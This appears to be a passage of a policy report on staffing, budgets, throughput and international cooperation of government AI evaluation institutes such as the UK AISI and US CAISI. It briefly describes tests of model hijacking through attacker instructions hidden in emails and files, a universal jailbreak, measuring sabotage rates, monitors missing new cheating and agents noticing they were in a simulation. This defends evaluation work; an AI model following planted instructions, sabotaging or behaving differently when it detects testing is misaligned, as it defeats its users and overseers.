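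The administration could also fund CAISI without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1bn, and IFP estimates that managers can move roughly 70% of it. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations, but an institute that depends on such payments can't easily plan more than a year ahead.

### The European Union and smaller institutes

In 2025 the European Commission reported that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total is not comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff, because it included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and much of the office's work is regulation. Counting the technical staff in the office's AI safety unit, plus any outside experts it appoints, would be a better way to judge the EU's testing capacity.

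Smaller countries have started with much less. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50m over five years, and Australia committed about A$30m to its own in late 2025. Both amounts may have changed since. Budgets of this size would support a few dozen people at most, enough to test one or two kinds of risk or to contribute to joint evaluations.

### Competing with private pay

In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000, though the maximum may have changed since. Its advertisement for a director offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the best-paid engineers can earn nearly as much as the director. The civil service also pays an employer's pension contribution of 28.97%, worth £28,970 on a salary of £100,000. This is valuable to someone planning a long public career, but perhaps less so to a 28-year-old researcher who expects to stay for two years.

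Ordinary US federal pay in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025. IFP argues that senior researchers and team leaders will need higher pay, which the government can offer through special categories for scientific posts. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for limited "tours of duty" in public service.

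Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that lower pay has not stopped AISI from recruiting well. The work itself is probably a large part of the reason. Few jobs outside the developers let someone test an unreleased model with its filters off, and fewer still put the results in front of ministers. An institute that loses access to models may therefore lose researchers as well as evaluations, because those who came for that work would have less reason to accept the lower pay.

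Hiring speed can matter as much as salary. In its account of AISI's recruitment, the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. British law normally requires departments to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes far longer, but it lets the Commission grant exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI asked for help in 2024.

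The Commission responded with "class approvals". Under an ordinary exception, a department needs approval for each senior appointment. A class approval instead lets AISI choose people itself, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports its appointments to the Commission, which publishes the senior ones every six months. The Commission began with a small number of posts and allowed more once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting. It has since extended class approvals to other organisations.

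This is a good model for a new institute, because it makes hiring faster without letting managers appoint whomever they like. It is less fair, though, because a qualified person who never hears about a post cannot apply for it. Publishing the names helps outsiders spot favouritism, but only after the appointment.

The Commission counts people as Pay Band 2 if either their grade or their salary qualifies. Software engineers on the list are therefore probably there because of their salary, and may not manage anyone. An institute needs a way to pay technical staff as much as senior managers without moving them into management.

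Nationality rules further reduce the number of candidates. The advertised post of AISI director required a security check and was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans with settled status, so an American citizen would not normally qualify.

### Two-year appointments and turnover

All 15 AISI appointments on the Commission's list were for 24 months. Short terms suit people who want to work in government for a while, and they bring in recent experience from a field that changes quickly. But much of that experience comes from developers, and many staff will go back to them when they leave. Short terms also mean the institute has to recruit constantly.

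The number of people an institute must hire each year to stay the same size is its number of staff divided by their average length of service in years. An institute with 100 technical staff who each serve two years must therefore hire 50 people a year. If half of them stayed for a second two-year term, average service would rise to three years and the institute would need about 33 hires a year.

Slow hiring makes this worse. If employees stay two years and each post then stands empty for three months, about 11 of 100 posts are vacant at any time. If each newcomer also needs three months to become useful, the institute loses the work of another 11. Cutting the gap between employees to one month would reduce the vacancies from 11 to 4.

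These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for AISI. Some of its staff may hold permanent posts, and people on fixed terms may win permanent ones in open competition. But the published appointments suggest that many terms could end close together. The Commission heard about all 15 appointments between April and October 2025, so most of those terms will probably end during 2027. The appointees include the heads of testing and alignment and the official responsible for information security. An institute can avoid losing so many leaders at once by staggering the end dates and deciding on renewals at least six months ahead.

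Changes of leadership add to the disruption. The advertisement for AISI's director set an expectation, but not a contractual requirement, of at least three years in post. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The American institute has been much less stable. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

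AISI is also losing its parent department. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government had decided to disband DSIT and create a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. AISI can keep testing in the meantime, but the Commission granted its hiring exceptions through DSIT. The new department needs to make sure these exceptions continue, or AISI could have to return to ordinary recruitment just as many of its 2025 appointments end.

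### Paying for computing power

Supercomputers are of little use for testing closed models, which requires enough money or credit to pay for tokens. They are more useful for testing open-weight models and for an institute's own research.

The computing budget for one evaluation is roughly the cost per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per task and the number of tasks. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850. Looking for rare behaviour costs far more. Bringing the upper bound on a model's rate of sabotage down to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs with no sabotage, which would cost $504,000 at $168 each.

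IFP sets computing at 8% of spending on staff and overheads. In its $84m budget, that comes to about $5.7m a year, which would pay for 11 such studies and nothing else. That looks generous for testing what models can do but rather tight for checking whether they misbehave. A new institute should therefore base its computing budget on the questions it wants to answer, not on a fixed share of its payroll.

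Developers can reduce an institute's costs by donating credits for using their models. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. Such a gift would be risky for an institute that tests those companies' models, because a developer could reduce the amount of testing by reducing its donation. A set of range attempts costs a few thousand dollars, so an institute can pay for its own routine tests.

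### What to ask an institute about its staff

Headcounts and budgets are easy to publish but don't show how many people are available to test the next model. The measures below give a better idea. The last column shows what AISI or its regulator has made public and what someone would probably have to ask for.

| Measure | Definition | British figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical full-time equivalents | Technical staff, with part-timers counted by the share of a full week they work | Published only as a headcount of over 100 |
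| Share assigned to testing | Technical staff time spent on evaluations, divided by all technical staff time | Ask |
| Vacancy rate | Funded posts that are empty, divided by all funded posts | Ask |
| Time to hire | Median days from advertising a post, or first contacting a candidate, to the person's first day | Ask |
| Turnover | Staff who left in the past 12 months, divided by average staff numbers in that period | Ask |
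| Median tenure | The length of service that half of current staff exceed | Ask; the lengths of some senior appointments are public |
| Computing budget per evaluation | Spending on model use and hardware for one evaluation | Costs published for some cyber range attempts; ask for the rest |

The share of technical staff assigned to testing matters most. AISI's technical staff also research alignment, build tools such as Inspect and study the effects of AI on society. Two institutes with 100 technical staff each could therefore have very different numbers of testers available when a developer offers four days of access.

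A short median tenure can reflect growth rather than departures. In an institute that has grown from 30 technical staff to 100 in a couple of years, most people are new even if nobody has left. Turnover helps to separate the two. It also helps to know how many leavers had reached the end of a fixed term and how many resigned early, because a wave of resignations needs a different remedy from expiring contracts.

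A parliamentary question can produce useful numbers, as the 2023 answer about the taskforce's 14 researchers shows. Another answer covered i.AI, a separate British government unit that builds AI tools for the civil service. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reported a minister's statement that the unit had just over 40 staff, a little more than 60% of its intended size. These figures imply a target of about 67 and a shortfall of nearly 40%. A similar question about AISI would give its vacancy rate.

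A question about AISI's staffing should ask for numbers on a fixed date, such as how many technical full-time equivalents it employed on 1 January, how many funded technical posts were vacant that day, and how many technical staff had left in the previous 12 months. A question like "Is the institute adequately staffed?" could be answered with just "yes". Asking for the same numbers each year would show a trend. Members of the public can also request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally requires an answer within 20 working days, though a department can refuse if the work would cost too much or the answer would harm national security.

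Select committees can ask follow-up questions in person, but meetings may take a while to arrange. In 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI that its July meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI then offered fell in the party conference recess, when members were unavailable.

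## Measuring throughput

A government can't tell from a staff list how much testing it gets for its money. Institutes usually report this as a count. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems between November 2023 and December 2025, a little over one a month. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The institute's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has no newer total.

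These totals are not directly comparable, although they make the smaller American institute look busier than the British one. AISI counted systems, while CAISI counted evaluations, so a model that CAISI tested both before and after release may appear twice. Neither total separates quick tests from long ones.

Two reports from July 2026 each add one to a count of models tested, though their tests differ greatly in scope. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine sets of capability tasks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding an attacker's instructions in emails and documents, and measured how readily it answered malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology questions. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3, which consisted of one set of 41 exploit-writing tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

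### Six better measures

The table defines six measures that an institute could publish every year.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Throughput in a risk area | Evaluations completed in that area at a stated depth ÷ months in the period |
| Coverage | Relevant releases tested ÷ all relevant releases |
| Turnaround time | Date of delivering the findings − date of receiving access |
| Depth | Computing: tasks × attempts per task × token limit per attempt. Staff: evaluator-weeks |
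| Retest rate | Fixes that the institute retested ÷ fixes that developers reported |
| Change rate | Findings that led to a documented change ÷ findings delivered |

Throughput should be measured separately for each risk area. Otherwise an institute that ran 20 cyber tests and one biology test would look the same as one that divided its work evenly.

Coverage depends on which releases count as relevant, so an institute should settle this before the year begins, for example by including every model that a developer presents as its most capable. It should also define what counts as a test. CAISI ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 as a comparison model in its GLM-5.2 assessment, but NIST's list of publications includes no assessment of Kimi K2.6 itself, so whether CAISI covered that release depends on the definition. The institute should report coverage before release as a separate figure.

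Median turnaround is more useful than the average because one evaluation that drags on for months can distort the average. The institute should also publish its longest turnaround and include evaluations that are still unfinished. Leaving those out would make turnaround look faster than it is, especially when the backlog is at its worst.

Depth has no single unit, and even token counts can be defined differently. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 up to 1 million "weighted" tokens for some agent tasks, while AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 100 million tokens on the cyber range. These limits aren't directly comparable, because CAISI's formula counts output in full, new input at 23% and all input at a further 2%. An agent rereads its own history at every step, so most of its tokens are old input. For example, if an attempt used 1 million output tokens and 99 million input tokens, of which 1 million were new,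 its 100 million tokens would count as about 3.2 million weighted tokens.

Retest and change rates will often involve small numbers, so an institute should publish the counts, such as "3 of 4", along with the percentages. A change can be a new filter, a delayed launch or a warning to hospitals. The institute also needs to record how serious each finding was, so that a universal jailbreak counts for more than a spelling mistake in a refusal message.

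### What the public record shows

Public documents allow a rough estimate of speed for Chinese models, because outsiders can usually start testing these models soon after release.

| Model | Released | American report published | Days between | Published scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Eight capability benchmarks; censorship in four languages |
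| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated in the report | 1 May 2026 | Unknown | Nine capability benchmarks; cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Nine capability benchmarks; hijacking; cyber and biology safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | One cyber benchmark; one cyber range |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Cyber |

The dates for Kimi K2 Thinking come from CAISI, and the release date for GLM-5.3 comes from NIST. The publication date for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the model.

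Apart from the Kimi K3 report, these reports took about a month, which is longer than the testing took. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later (CAISI, 2026). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) says only that the evaluation took place in April, so testing began no more than 30 days before publication.

The Kimi K3 report came out much faster but was narrower in scope. Its estimate of the model's overall cyber skill rests on a single benchmark, so it has wider error bars than the estimates for other models. The scope was narrow partly because of the speed, but also because Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and AISI and CAISI explained that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They called the result preliminary and updated the report on 12 August.

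A later report can also be more thorough. On 30 October, 77 days after GLM-5.3's release, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a note and a detailed report on the model's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at this task. Without a measure of depth, nobody can tell whether the institute took longer than CAISI because it worked more slowly or because it did more.

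An institute may receive a closed model before launch, so the gap between the model's release and the institute's report is a poor measure of turnaround time. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra 21 days after it got access, but OpenAI's system card had come out two weeks before AISI's post. If OpenAI used AISI's findings in the card, the real turnaround was about a week.

Publication counts also miss most of the work. When CAISI claimed more than 40 evaluations, it had about five public reports on particular models, or roughly one for every eight evaluations. Two covered its joint tests with AISI in late 2024, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1. The others were NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, and the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

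The American share of published work may have fallen further since. In June 2026, responding to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked two White House officials to let it continue as far as possible. CAISI still published three more model assessments between July and September, but all were of Chinese models, so outsiders have almost no recent evidence of how much it tests American ones.

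The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a richer public record, but it is uneven across risk areas. Between January and late October 2026, AISI published four blog posts whose titles name a model under test: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Three are about cyber skill and the other is about unauthorised attacks in simulations. None is about biology or chemistry, although AISI tests models in both areas. The reason may be security, but outsiders therefore cannot calculate AISI's throughput in those areas.

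Coverage can be estimated only for particular episodes. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September, when the White House was asking them to hold models back from AISI, so AISI probably evaluated none of the three before release.

Evidence about findings is thinner still. Transformer reported, from its own reading of the GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable system cards, that AISI received several credits and CAISI received none. The article doesn't list the vulnerabilities, describe their severity or identify which ones the developers fixed. Using the comparison to measure output would first require recording those details from the cards.

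Even an accurate count of credits would leave out some useful work. A system card describes a model at launch, so it cannot include later checks such as CAISI's test of the retrained filter on Fable 5, which counts toward the retest rate. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 counts toward the change rate because OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, but it is not a completed retest because AISI could not check the final version.

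### How many evaluations a team can do

The number of models an institute can test in a year is its available evaluator-weeks divided by the evaluator-weeks each model needs. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff, about as many as AISI reports, who each work 44 weeks a year after holidays and training and spend 40% of that time on testing. It then has 100 × 0.4 × 44 = 1,760 evaluator-weeks a year. If each model needs 30, the institute can test at most 58 models a year.

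The 40% and the 30 evaluator-weeks per model are illustrative assumptions, not AISI's figures. The result depends on both, and doubling the time to 60 evaluator-weeks per model halves the limit to 29.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to replace tests, which become less useful as models solve them. If this work takes a quarter of testing time, 1,320 evaluator-weeks remain, enough for 44 models. A large new cyber range is especially time-consuming to build. Five people working on one for 22 weeks would use 110 evaluator-weeks, nearly as much as four evaluations.

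A more serious flaw is the assumption that any evaluator can do any job. Suppose four of the 40 full-time testers are biologists, who together provide 176 weeks of work a year. If each full evaluation takes six of those weeks, the institute can complete only 29 a year, however many software engineers it has. Hiring a fifth biologist would raise that limit to 36. The institute should therefore calculate its capacity separately for each scarce skill.

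### Why models have to wait

Yearly capacity doesn't measure waiting times. Suppose two teams each take 0.75 months per model. Together they finish 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.67 models a month. If three arrive each month, the backlog grows by a third of a model a month, or four a year. A model that arrives at the end of the first year would wait about a month and a half before anyone started on it.

The obvious remedy is to make capacity exceed arrivals, but a small margin is not enough. In the simplest queue model, the average time that a model spends waiting and being tested is

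time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates measured in models per month. The formula comes from two results. If the institute is busy for a share *r* of the time, the average number of models in the system is *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). Dividing that number by the arrival rate gives the average time each model spends there.

The table applies the formula to an institute that can test four models a month.

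| Arrivals per month | Share of time busy | Average time in the system | Average number of models in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 75% | 1 month | 3 |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months | 9 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 months | 19 |

Testing takes an average of a quarter of a month in every row, and the rest is waiting. A 20% rise in arrivals, from 3 to 3.6 a month, makes the whole process two and a half times as long. The institute has to be idle 25% of the time to keep the whole process to a month, though a finance ministry might see that as wasteful.

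The formula relies on the strong assumptions that a single team tests one model at a time in order of arrival, that models arrive at random and independently of each other, that testing times vary widely around their average, and that every model waits as long as necessary. The results are long-run averages, so they describe a typical month poorly.

Developers watch each other and often launch models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their three models of 22 September 2026. If all three had reached an institute that day, and it had evaluated them one at a time, taking exactly a quarter of a month for each, it would have finished the last one after about three weeks. If they had arrived ten days apart, it would have finished each about a week after it arrived, with the same monthly total.

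Developers also do not hold a model back until the institute has staff free to test it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had offered the same four days of early access to all three models, the institute would have had to split its staff or leave a model out. Under a fixed deadline, an overloaded institute therefore runs shallower tests or covers fewer models, but its published turnaround time may still look excellent, which is a good reason to read the measures together.

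Stoppages have a similar effect. If an institute that receives three models a month stops testing for nine weeks, as AISI did with its riskiest cyber tests, about six models pile up. If it can test four a month, it clears only one model from the backlog each month and needs half a year to catch up.

### How the computing budget changes the score

In July 2026 UK AISI published evidence that the depth of a test affects what it finds. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran frontier models with small and large token limits and measured how their scores changed on cyber, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The study followed *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier work with Irregular. MLex reported on the newer study on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

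On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token limit. Around 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On two public sets of software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, raising the limit to as much as 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

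The effect on time horizons was larger. The best models could complete cyber tasks that take people roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks when given 50 million. A minister who heard only the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do. The 14-hour figure is less certain, though, because AISI has few human timings for tasks longer than eight hours.

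The token budget also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same difference applied to AISI's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, which used the smaller budget, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. This figure is only rough, because the two estimates cover different periods. But an institute that never raises its token limits will probably miss a growing share of what new models can do, even though its recorded depth stays constant.

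A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI compared how long a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks took millions, and one-week tasks would take billions. The comparison includes only tasks that some model solved, so the hardest tasks may follow a different pattern.

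Several short attempts can't always replace a long one. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on AISI's evidence all ten would fail. An institute should therefore publish the number of attempts and the token limit per attempt, as well as the total number of tokens.

Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks models gain most when they can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. METR (2026) draws a sensible practical rule from the same pattern: a raw score is fine if extra spending barely changes it, but if extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to take spending into account.

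### More evaluations or deeper ones

AISI's suite for GPT-5.5 had 95 narrow cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch. With ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a full run would use at most 2.4 billion tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the maximum would be 47.5 billion, as many as 20 full runs at the lower limit. In practice the difference is smaller, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. Only attempts that haven't succeeded within 2.5 million tokens would use more.

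Adding tasks to a test narrows the error bars on its score. A low token limit makes the score too low, and correcting that requires a higher limit, because adding tasks at the same limit only makes the score more precise.

An institute that ran only short cyber tests would have missed GLM-5.2's weakness at sustained attacks. The AI Security Institute found that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, four months behind the frontier, but more like Claude Opus 4.5 on the longer cyber ranges, seven months behind. CAISI, using narrow benchmarks, also found it comparable to Opus 4.6.

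Making each evaluation more thorough also takes staff time, which a count of models evaluated doesn't measure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* argues that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. CAISI found that maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out errors in its own setup.

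Testing in depth matters most when the result could change a decision. If a quick test shows that a model is far behind models already on sale, its exact score matters little. If a model may have crossed a threshold at which its developer or government would act, the institute should keep raising the token limit until the score levels off. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets" and to predict scores at high token limits from runs at lower ones. Until it succeeds, an institute can at least report scores at two or three limits, so readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

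### Choosing what to test

An institute that can't test every model in depth needs a rule for choosing among them. In early 2024, the AI Security Institute listed three reasons to test or retest a model. First, the model might beat the previous best on general benchmarks. Second, its developer might change it significantly, for example by adding web search, a longer memory for text or a service that lets customers retrain it. Third, outside developments, such as new software for running agents or new ways around safeguards, might make it more capable.

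These are good triggers for retesting, but they create a lot of work. A single new jailbreak technique could justify retesting every model on the market. Planners should therefore count retests as arrivals when they estimate the queue.

The table compares two ways to use the 1,760 evaluator-weeks from the earlier illustration. The effort for each level is invented.

| Level of test | Evaluator-weeks each | Uniform plan | Mixed plan |
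|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| Standard | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Deep | 90 | 0 | 7 |
| Models tested | | 58 | 93 |
| Evaluator-weeks used | | 1,740 | 1,710 |

The mixed plan covers 60% more models and examines seven of them three times as thoroughly. It works only if screening reliably picks out the models that need more attention, because a dangerous model that screening misses gets five weeks of work instead of 30.

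Screening should not rely on the developer's own scores. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are private. An exaggerated claim like this wastes an institute's time, but a developer that understated a model's abilities could lead the institute to skip a deep test.

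CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams, item response theory, that can make screening cheaper. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Once CAISI has estimated the difficulties from earlier models, it can run a new model on some of the tasks and predict the rest. It did this for V4 Pro on a set of 285 hacking challenges and estimated a score of 32%.

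The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability. A model that is mediocre at most hacking but very good at one technique would violate that assumption, and it could be the kind of model an institute needs to find. Random spot checks outside the predicted range would catch some of these models.

### What automation can speed up

Some parts of an evaluation, such as searching transcripts and deciding when to stop a test, are already largely automatic. CAISI's hijacking tests use a system that searches for attacks suited to each model. CAISI runs its agent tests with Inspect's standard agent, so it doesn't have to build its own. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations.

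The gain from automation depends on how much of the work it can take over. Suppose that running tests, marking answers and a first reading of transcripts take up half of the 30 evaluator-weeks each model needs. If automation halves that time, a model needs 22.5 evaluator-weeks and yearly capacity rises from 58 models to 78. If automation eliminated that time, capacity would reach 117. Faster software could not raise it further, because all the remaining time would go to designing tasks, judging odd behaviour and dealing with developers.

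Automatic marking also brings new errors. A grading model may give higher marks to answers that sound like its own, and a monitor may miss a new way of cheating. In 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are. An institute that automates marking should use some of the time it saves to have people re-mark a random sample of results.

### How targets can be gamed

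The number of models tested is the easiest target to game. With 1,760 evaluator-weeks a year, an institute could spend five evaluator-weeks screening each model and report 352 models tested, six times as many as with standard tests. It could also count each size or version of a model separately. Staff could do this without lying, and might not notice the gradual change, since each shortcut would look reasonable in a busy week.

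The other measures can also be gamed. An institute can raise its coverage by deciding that the models it missed were not relevant. It can improve its turnaround time by counting from when testing begins instead of when it gets access, or by labelling thin results as preliminary and never finishing them. If ministers reward depth, staff can spend tokens on tests where scores have already levelled off. An institute can raise its retest rate by rerunning only the one attack that the developer is known to have blocked.

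The change rate is especially easy to misread. It can be high even when a developer accepts ten trivial suggestions and ignores the serious one. An institute that tests a very well-protected model may find little to change, even if its testing is good. The rate is more useful for following up individual findings than for setting a target.

Developers can also distort an institute's figures. If a company hands over a model three days before launch, or sends a copy with misconfigured filters, coverage and depth will fall through no fault of the evaluators. The institute should log when it asked for access, when it got working access and how long each interruption lasted.

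Fixing the rules in advance prevents some of this. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worst. An institute can do the same with its performance figures by publishing, before the year begins, the list of relevant releases, the minimum depth of a standard test and the rule for when the clock starts. It can add releases later but should mark them as additions.

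An outside auditor can then pick a few evaluations at random and compare the published dates, token limits and numbers of attempts with the institute's logs. For classified tests, the auditor would need clearance but could still publish whether the figures matched. The auditor should also pick a few releases that the institute did not test and ask why, because those releases don't appear in the logs of completed evaluations.

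## Dividing the work with other countries and private evaluators

National institutes sometimes repeat each other's work. AISI and CAISI both evaluated GLM-5.2, and CAISI and Japan's institute both evaluated GLM-5.3. A second result from different tests makes the first more credible, but a third or fourth adds little and takes staff away from other tests. An institute with few evaluators therefore has to decide which tests to run itself and which to share with allies or buy from private firms.

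### Which tests a state should keep

Some tests are too sensitive to share at all. A test based on intelligence about a hostile state's plans, or on the real layout of a national power network, would help an attacker who got hold of it. National institutes run other tests themselves because nobody else will. A foreign institute has little reason to check how well a model writes scam messages in Telugu, or whether it could attack a small country's payment system.

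The state should also ask which decisions it would have to make without the necessary information if a partner suddenly stopped sharing. Even close allies can do this. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold models from Britain.

When a test takes much longer to build than to run, countries can avoid most of the duplicated work by sharing the test and running it separately. Suppose three institutes want a large cyber range that takes 110 evaluator-weeks to build and 5 to run on a new model (both figures are illustrative). If each builds and runs its own, the first model takes 345 evaluator-weeks in total. If one builds the range and gives the others copies, the total is 125, and each still gets its own result. If only one institute builds and runs it, the total is 115, which saves just ten more evaluator-weeks, and the other two countries have to trust its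 result.

It is therefore usually best for an institute to share the work of building a test but keep the ability to run it itself. The drawbacks are that each extra copy makes a leak of the tasks more likely, and that a flaw in a shared test will mislead everyone who uses it.

| Test | Sensible arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on copies of national networks; tests based on intelligence | Run it alone | Secrecy |
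| Weapons and cyber tests of new closed models | Run it, using tasks built with close allies | Harm if a partner withdraws |
| Fraud and privacy tests in national languages | Run it, using shared software | Few others can do it well |
| Standard benchmarks on open-weight models | Share or buy | Anyone can repeat the test |
| Audits of a developer's security and internal rules | Buy, with public spot checks | Other industries have a mature market for such audits |

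### What the institutes have done together

Countries share this work mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

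The network mostly produces shared methods. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to tests that software can score without direct human judgement. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guide is also meant for private evaluators. Members agree less about testing whole AI systems, meaning a model together with its tools and safeguards. After their December meeting, the AI Security Institute reported a consensus that evaluators should test such systems, but no consensus on how to do it. Members also have national aims. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

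*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the network's third joint exercise, which dealt with AI agents. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed among them, though the cyber testers used CAISI's version of a public benchmark. The results first appeared in July 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), so the scores are for models that are now old. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores.

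Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained an attacker's instructions. A third group was vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, like a request to publish a list of posts, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not harm anyone. Singapore ran the tests, and the participating institutes divided up the translation and marking by language. Two other models also marked the results.

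The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These scores reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the vague tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks and one run of each, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about 8 points either way. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the agents' safety across languages.

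One marking model disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient. For example, when a task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless. A country that buys a fully automated test in its own language could therefore get the wrong verdict on a third of the tasks or more, and it would need fluent speakers to catch the errors.

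Some of the other lessons are practical:

- Translate a task and its tools together. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool, and the tool then failed.
- Make simulated tools behave like real ones. Agents used ordinary GitHub search commands that the imitation did not support, and some noticed that they were in a simulation.
- Agree beforehand on doubtful cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.
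- Report a separate pass rate for each kind of task, because a single overall figure is hard to interpret.

Britain led the cyber strand, which measured how much a tester's choice of settings affects the score. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges, one with 40 tasks and one with 79. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. More randomness in the output lowered one model's scores but not the other's. The choice of challenge set had by far the largest effect. Five attempts per task gave nearly as steady a result as ten, so institutes can sometimes halve their computing costs.

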